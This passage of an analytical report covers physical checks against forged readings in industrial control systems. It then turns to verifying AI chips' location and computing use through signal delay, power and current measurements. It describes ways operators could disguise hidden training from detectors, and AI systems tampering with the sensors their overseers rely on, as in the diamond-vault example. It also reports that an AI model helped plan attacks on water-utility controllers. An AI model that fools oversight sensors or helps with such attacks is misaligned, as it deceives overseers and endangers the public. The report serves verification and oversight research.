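Even when attackers falsified readings, they apparently did not calculate the false values from a physical model, unlike the attacker in Liu and colleagues' theorem. Stuxnet, for example, replayed old readings.

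### What AI assistance changes

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on Siemens S7 controllers, which are widely used in industry. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes AI-generated programs, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, that can read and change a controller's data. The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets and testing methods so that they can cause disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies' advisory reports no falsified sensor readings.

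The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools, but they do not quantify the reduction. According to Forkast, Siemens pointed out that the advisory contains no new vulnerabilities, only new ways to exploit known weaknesses. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports a separate test showing that Anthropic's model Claude could help plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. This is good evidence that AI reduces the labour of attacking controllers, but it does not show that anyone has used AI to forge consistent readings.

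AI could still make parts of the forgery easier. To keep false readings consistent, an attacker has to know how the real ones are related, and the agencies report that attackers are already using read access to understand their targets. Xiao and Weng trained a model on 1,440 sets of past readings, one day's worth at one set a minute, and it learned to produce convincing false readings for simulated grids. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant had access for much longer than a day. AI might also help an attacker break into more devices and so control more readings.

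AI has less effect on the limits to the damage an undetected attacker can do. Urbina and colleagues calculated these limits for an attacker who already knows the model, the test and the threshold, so using AI to learn them would not let an attacker exceed the limits. AI is a greater threat to defences that depend on the attacker's ignorance. For example, by making stolen data easier to analyse, it weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that a grid's layout is hard to learn.

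AI also makes simpler attacks easier. An attacker who can quickly write a program that stops a controller has even less reason to work out a consistent set of false readings. It is therefore uncertain whether AI will make forged readings more or less common while so many controllers remain poorly protected.

### What operators use and what agencies ask for

Operators routinely run physics-consistency checks mainly in power grids, where they use the residual test. They adopted the test to find faulty meters and errors in the grid model, so its wide use is little evidence of how well they can defend grids against forged data.

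There is much less evidence of use in factories and water plants. Most of the systems described earlier ran on testbeds or recorded data, and Johns Hopkins APL's work at a local water-treatment plant was a trial. Some operators may run similar checks without publishing anything about them, so the extent of deployment is unclear.

The August advisory concentrates on networks and devices. The agencies tell operators to list their controllers, install security updates, disconnect controllers from the internet and restrict who can change them. They also recommend monitoring for connections from unusual computers, changes outside maintenance periods and departures from a baseline of normal behaviour. They do not ask operators to test whether readings obey physical laws, such as whether a tank's reported level matches its flows.

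Other investigators gave similar advice. After the Lviv attack, Graham and colleagues recommended five controls from the training institute SANS: an incident response plan, a defensible network design, network monitoring, secure remote access and a vulnerability management programme. CERT Polska's recommendations after the attack on the smaller plant mostly concern network separation, passwords and logs.

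These priorities make sense given how the attacks happened. If an attacker can stop a turbine with one command, better analysis of the turbine's readings will not prevent the shutdown. But physics-consistency checks can detect attacks that network monitoring misses. If an attacker heats a temperature sensor or takes over its electronics, the false reading travels from the usual device to the usual controller at the usual time, so the network traffic looks normal.

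### Attacks missing from the record

We cannot tell from these cases how common forged readings are. Two of the six attacks with detailed public accounts reportedly involved false readings. Even if the six were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The sample is also biased, because attacks that cause a blackout or leave malware behind are far more likely to become public, while a successful forgery might be mistaken for a worn pump or a bad batch of sensors.

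Most incidents never get a public technical report. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents that affected critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Even basic facts about the incident at the British power plant are unclear, including whether anyone reported it to the centre. The Irish Times reports that the centre is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated operators, while Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* relays a claim that someone reported the incident to the centre. Both could be true if such a small generator is not a regulated operator.

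Recovery can also destroy evidence. Staff at the smaller Polish plant shortened the outage by resetting their controllers, but this erased the controllers' logs. The attackers destroyed other records, and investigators took more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, they succeeded only because one router ran older software that kept its logs after a reset.

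CERT Polska now urges operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which is more than the European Union's NIS2 law requires. These reports would be more useful for finding forged readings if operators also kept the original sensor data, because investigators could later check it against physical laws even if nobody suspected an attack at the time.

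## Using physical quantities to oversee AI

Governments that restrict exports of AI chips, or that might one day agree to limit large AI training runs, have to check claims from people with a reason to lie. A company may say its chips are in Malaysia, or that it uses its data centre only to answer customers' questions. Some researchers propose testing such claims against physical quantities that are hard to fake, such as the time a signal takes to arrive or the electricity a building uses. Overseers can also use sensors to check what an AI system reports about its own work, as long as the AI cannot influence the sensors.

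These researchers usually compare their proposals with nuclear inspections. The parallels with power grids and industrial plants are this report's inferences, except where a named study draws them.

| Claim | Physical limit | Who should control the sensor | Independent reading | What a consistent forgery needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip is in a permitted region | No signal outruns light | A trusted party with servers in known places | Chip register, inspections | The chip's secret key, or control of a server |
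| A data centre runs only declared work | Computing uses energy, which ends up as heat | An outside inspector | Heat in the cooling water, a repeat of the declared work | Hidden work that draws the same power as declared work, or control of the sensors |
| An AI's task ended as reported | Depends on the task | Someone whose sensors the AI cannot reach | A different kind of sensor | Control of every sensor, or a substitute that produces the same readings |

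### How far away a chip can be

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits its distance from the sender. If the answer comes back after *t* milliseconds, then

greatest distance = 200 × *t* / 2 km

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses a signal's round-trip time to limit how far away a chip can be. If signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, a 10 ms round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km. The paper also gives a more conservative limit, because radio and satellite signals can travel at up to 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. Using that speed raises the limit to 1,500 km, but no one can get around it with a faster signal.

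Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia, the server is in Singapore, and an inspector wants to rule out that the chip is on Hainan, a Chinese island almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Round trip (ms) | Greatest distance in fibre (km) | Greatest distance in a vacuum (km) | Does this rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 750 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 | Yes |
| 15 | 1,500 | 2,250 | Only if the signal used fibre |
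| 25 | 2,500 | 3,750 | No |

An operator can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look farther from the server. A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer may not mean the chip is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one of IAPS's examples, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. After trying the vacuum-speed rule on real response times, IAPS expected chips in permitted places to fail it often, perhaps more than half the time.

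*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine delays from several servers to estimate where a chip is. Extra delay on some routes can shift this estimate, so it is easier to distort than a fixed time limit. IAPS recommends a fixed limit for this reason, citing a 2010 experiment in which added delay moved an estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. If a chip misses the limit, the inspector has not ruled out a forbidden location and needs other evidence.

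The reply delay limits how far away a chip can be only if that chip sent the reply. Modern AI chips contain a secret key that they can use to sign a reply to a fresh challenge, so a recording of an old reply is useless. The signature doesn't show where the chip is, so the delay is still needed to limit its distance.

Faking a location within the limit would require either the chip's key or control of the server that measures the delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection for the key would make the check much more trustworthy. The server serves as a protected meter, so it matters who owns it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

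The check reveals little about a chip's owner because it usually locates the chip only to within a country. A device could also deliberately delay its answer until it was just fast enough to confirm that the chip was in the permitted region. GPS is far more precise, but it is easy to spoof and its signals may not reach inside a data centre.

### Chips in transit and dummy servers

A chip cannot respond to the delay check until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out, the check cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. According to Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and ship them to China.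 A register of chips would help, because an inspector could ask why a chip that left the factory months ago has never responded.

Inspections can also fail. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for the missing servers. An inspector who read only the labels would have found the expected number of machines. But a replica has no secret key, so it could not have answered a cryptographic challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with a signed reply from a working chip.

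They also propose a much slower version of the delay check. The export authority would pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A chip could fly in from another country within that time, so the deadline alone is weak evidence of where the chip was. Requiring owners to use an established shipping company makes it harder to hide where the parcel came from.

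### Location checks in products and law

Location checks have moved from proposals to products. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that a year later Nvidia said specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has also confirmed it is developing checks based on the communication delay between a chip and Nvidia's own servers. The seller of the chips would then be responsible for the measurement, a conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

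Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They list the method among those possible within about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as high but allows two to four years. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the main bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

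That bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025 and originally gave the industry 180 days to comply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the revised text, which allows one year and lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including delay checks and "periodic on-site audits." Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since an operator who knows the date can prepare.

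In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the annual US defence bill. By November, lawmakers were considering three chip bills for it, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the same package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). The requirement was not yet law then.

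CSET's assessment is the most balanced of these sources. It finds that delay checks, backed by physical inspections, would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price. It also warns that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

### Electricity and heat

Checking what chips do is harder than checking where they are. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed rules for training runs above a set amount of computing, with chips that would log their own activity for inspectors to analyse. But the operator physically controls the chips and could tamper with the logs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore adds sensors outside the chips, such as a power meter on the supply cable. An inspector could own the meter and seal it against tampering.

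A power meter can expose undeclared equipment. If an operator declares 10,000 chips that draw at most 1 kW each, the chips can use no more than 10 MW. A reading of 14 MW on the cables that feed them means at least 4 MW is going elsewhere. The same reading at the building's main supply would be less conclusive, because cooling, networking and power conversion could account for the difference. The inspector would have to measure those separately.

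Heat provides an independent reading of power use, because almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat that the cooling system has to remove. If water carries all the heat away, the heat balance from the Lviv example applies. At 10 MW and a temperature rise of 10 °C, the flow is about 239 litres a second. At 14 MW, the same flow would warm by 14 °C. To hide the extra 4 MW, an operator would have to falsify the power meter and at least one of the cooling readings by matching amounts. The heat balance would also reveal electricity that reached the chips without passing through the meter. This use of heat is an inference from industrial practice, since the recent studies of AI verification measure electricity and leave heat for later work.

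A reading of 10 MW agrees with the declaration but does not show what the chips computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a power meter would miss. Their model is

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *P* is the power, *F* is the number of arithmetic operations a second, *r* is the energy each operation uses, and *P*₀ is the power the machine uses for everything else. The meter shows only *P*. The operator influences *r* by choosing the data, the number format and the voltage, so a little expensive computing can draw the same power as a lot of cheap computing.

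Kimpson and colleagues measured the range of *r* on Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. In a common 16-bit number format, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). This twofold range matters for rules based on the amount of computing. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On these chips, 10²⁶ operations would use between 31 and 61 gigawatt-hours. If a meter showed that a company had used 45 gigawatt-hours on arithmetic, it could have run anywhere from 0.74 × 10²⁶ to 1.47 × 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector could not tell whether the run was above the threshold.

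The same range leaves room for hidden work. Suppose an operator declares work that takes up 42% of one chip's capacity, or about 131 trillion operations a second. Depending on *r*, this work uses between 144 and 287 watts, a difference of 143. *P*₀ can vary by another 41 watts. If the declared work uses as little power as possible, up to 184 watts could go to hidden computing before the total exceeded what the declared work alone could explain. The most efficient operations in the experiments, which used a faster 8-bit format, took 0.51 picojoules each. At that rate, 184 watts could power about 361 trillion operations a second, which is 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

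This is an upper limit, and it may not be reachable in any single run. In test runs, Kimpson and colleagues hid computing equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used. More information lowers the limit considerably.

| What the inspector can establish | Hidden computing the meter cannot rule out (% of one chip's capacity) |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116 |
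| Also the energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 34 |
| Also that hidden work would resemble either of two tested AI workloads | 7.1 |
| Also that the chip was never in its lowest idle state | 5.9 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which also determines its voltage. Inspectors do not yet have a deployable way to observe the clock speed, and without it, repeating the work hardly helps and the limit stays near 100%. The last two rows add assumptions about what an operator would want to hide. The experiments also used the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the limit to a building full of chips. If the limit applied uniformly across a data centre with 10,000 chips, even 5.9% would equal 590 chips.

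A power meter alone is weak evidence of the amount of computing, because many different workloads fit the same reading. The residual test in a power grid has a similar blind spot, although here the meter is accurate. Repeating the declared work helps, as an extra meter does, by supplying a second measurement that has to agree with the first.

### Telling training from other work

The pattern of power use over time contains more information than the total. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer AI chip, and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 17 AI models in training, which builds or adjusts a model, and in inference, which runs a finished one. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads.

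A program that learned from these recordings told the three groups apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Training stood out mainly because power drops briefly when the chip updates the model. The chip's built-in monitoring can also help classify workloads, but Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent those figures or replay them from a permitted workload. Stuxnet's makers used the same kind of replay against the centrifuge plant. To replay a current through the inspector's own probe, an operator would have to make the chip draw that current.

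Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested whether the program could catch each disguise after learning from the other three. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule for detecting the drop in power. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%, which is part of the burden of forgery.

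A classifier of this kind needs examples of what it is looking for, so it may miss a new disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs examples only of declared work. The operator declares every kind of work the chip will do, the inspector records the current during that work, and a program flags anything that looks different. Learned detectors in factories work in a similar way, but a factory's normal behaviour can change for many innocent reasons. An agreement can require AI operators to declare all their work, which makes any undeclared work a violation.

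Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The detector found all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and the chip was idle for most of that time. At that rate, detectors on 10,000 chips would send inspectors about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate during inference is uncertain because Kimpson tested less than half an hour of inference.

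The detector is only as reliable as the recordings of declared work. If the recordings leave out a permitted workload, the detector usually raises constant alarms, and the inspector can see that something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, the detector learns to accept training and raises no alarm when it happens later. In one test, the detector missed every instance of a well-hidden run when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set its alarm threshold.

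Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control the recording and later run known training on the chip to confirm that the detector reacts. Ordinary training may be too easy a test, because the corrupted detector still caught more than 99% of it. The known training has to resemble the declared work as closely as a hidden run would. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors match each warhead to a reference item and the hard part is proving that the reference is genuine.

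*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines the use of a single meter for a whole data centre, since putting a probe on every chip may be impractical. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls in step. The timing of this cycle drifts, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for tracking a tone whose frequency changes. Their model of training power comes from research on power-grid stability, where the same swings are an engineering problem.

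In simulation, the method needed only two readings a second to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Testing every five minutes would therefore produce about three false alarms a day. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but with a full day of data the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, that disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

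Watching for a full day improves detection much as a cumulative test improves on a single-step test. An operator can hide the rhythm for five minutes more easily than throughout a run that lasts weeks. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and the study's model of inference was partly invented. The single-chip experiments are better evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, while the simulation is a reason to test a meter on a real data centre.

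### When an AI can influence the sensors

A company that hides AI training has to produce sensor readings that satisfy an inspector. An AI system may be in a similar position if people judge its work by sensors it can affect. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using an imaginary vault with a diamond inside. An AI operates the vault's equipment to protect the diamond, and a person checks the result through a camera. One plan keeps the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The person sees the same picture in both cases.

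Researchers call this measurement tampering, and it can happen even if the AI does not want to deceive anyone. If people train or select an AI for plans that make the camera show a diamond, a plan to put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera scores as well as a plan to lock the diamond up.

Adding sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three sensors each have a 1% chance of wrongly showing that the diamond is present. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in a million cases. But if the sensors send their readings through one computer, and that computer has a 1% chance of being corrupted, all three will be wrong about once in a hundred cases. The grid operator faces the same problem when one terminal unit handles every reading from a substation.

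The search for a good plan can make agreement even less informative. Suppose that out of every 10,000 plans an AI considers, one keeps the diamond safe and ten fool all three sensors. If the AI stops at the first plan that passes all three sensor checks, it will choose a fooling plan ten times out of eleven. So although the three readings are strong evidence when the vault is untouched, they are weak evidence when the AI chose its plan because of them. Adding a fourth sensor that the AI cannot reach, and that only one in a hundred of the fooling plans would also fool, would reduce the chance of choosing a fooling plan to about one in eleven.

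Even sensors beyond the AI's control have limits. A scale under the diamond would detect the theft despite the screen, unless the thief left a stone of the same weight. The scale's reading would then be accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the diamond was still there. As in Pasqualetti and colleagues' theorem about undetectable attacks, no program could distinguish the swapped stone from the real diamond using the readings alone.

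Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for the missing information inside the AI. An AI that can predict what the camera will show may have to compute whether the diamond is there, so its internal calculations might contain more information than the picture does. They ask how to train the AI to report that information instead of what a person watching the camera would believe.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, made part of this problem testable. They built four sets of text examples, each with several measurements meant to show whether some outcome had occurred. A language model learned to predict the measurements. The task was to separate real successes from tampering in cases where every measurement was positive. Their methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the sets, but did not reach the best possible score.

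This is modest evidence that a model's internal activity can help when the measurements agree. The examples were prepared text, but the greater concern is an AI that acts and adapts to whatever people measure. Roger and colleagues listed training such an AI and developing better benchmarks as future work. Urbina and colleagues' experiments with an adaptive adversary suggest that testing with such an AI matters.

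The guarantee a power grid gets from protected meters also does not carry over directly, because it relies on equations that connect every reading to the grid's state. No comparable equation connects readings from a camera, a scale and a door sensor to whether the diamond is safe. People have to decide which readings would show that it is safe, and they may leave out something that matters.

### An accurate reading of the wrong thing

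The main objection to relying on physical quantities is that even an accurate measurement can be a poor substitute for what people want to know. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this point about export controls, arguing that a chip's location is "only meaningful in context". A chip may be where its owner says it is while a customer in another country rents it over the internet, and the delay check would correctly confirm the location without revealing anything about the customer.

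The power studies have the same limitation. An alarm from Kimpson's detector means the chip did something its operator had not declared, which could be hidden training or an unrelated calculation. The detector also flagged a test run that performed all the steps of training and then discarded every change to the model. The data-centre meter detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can set it off. None of these measurements could distinguish training a harmless model from training a dangerous one if both used the same computing in the same place.

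Avellar and Grunewald rate delay checks and on-site inspections, which establish where a chip is, as highly effective. They give a moderate rating to audits of how much computing cloud providers supply to customers, and a low rating to comparisons between a customer's declared use and its line of business. The checks that come closest to establishing a customer's purpose rely more on documents than on physical measurements, and are easier to fool.

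The objection shows that a physical reading cannot prove good intentions or safety, but it has less force when the reading tests a specific declaration. For example, an operator might declare that a data centre will only run inference. This is a claim about the work the chips do, and their power use can show that it is false. People still have to decide whether the rule makes AI safer, but they no longer have to take the operator's word that the rule was followed. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation.

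Physical checks also miss whatever lies outside the declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting individual nuclear facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to combine inspections with a wide range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities. An undeclared data centre would create a similar gap, because even a perfect meter measures only the electricity used in its own building.
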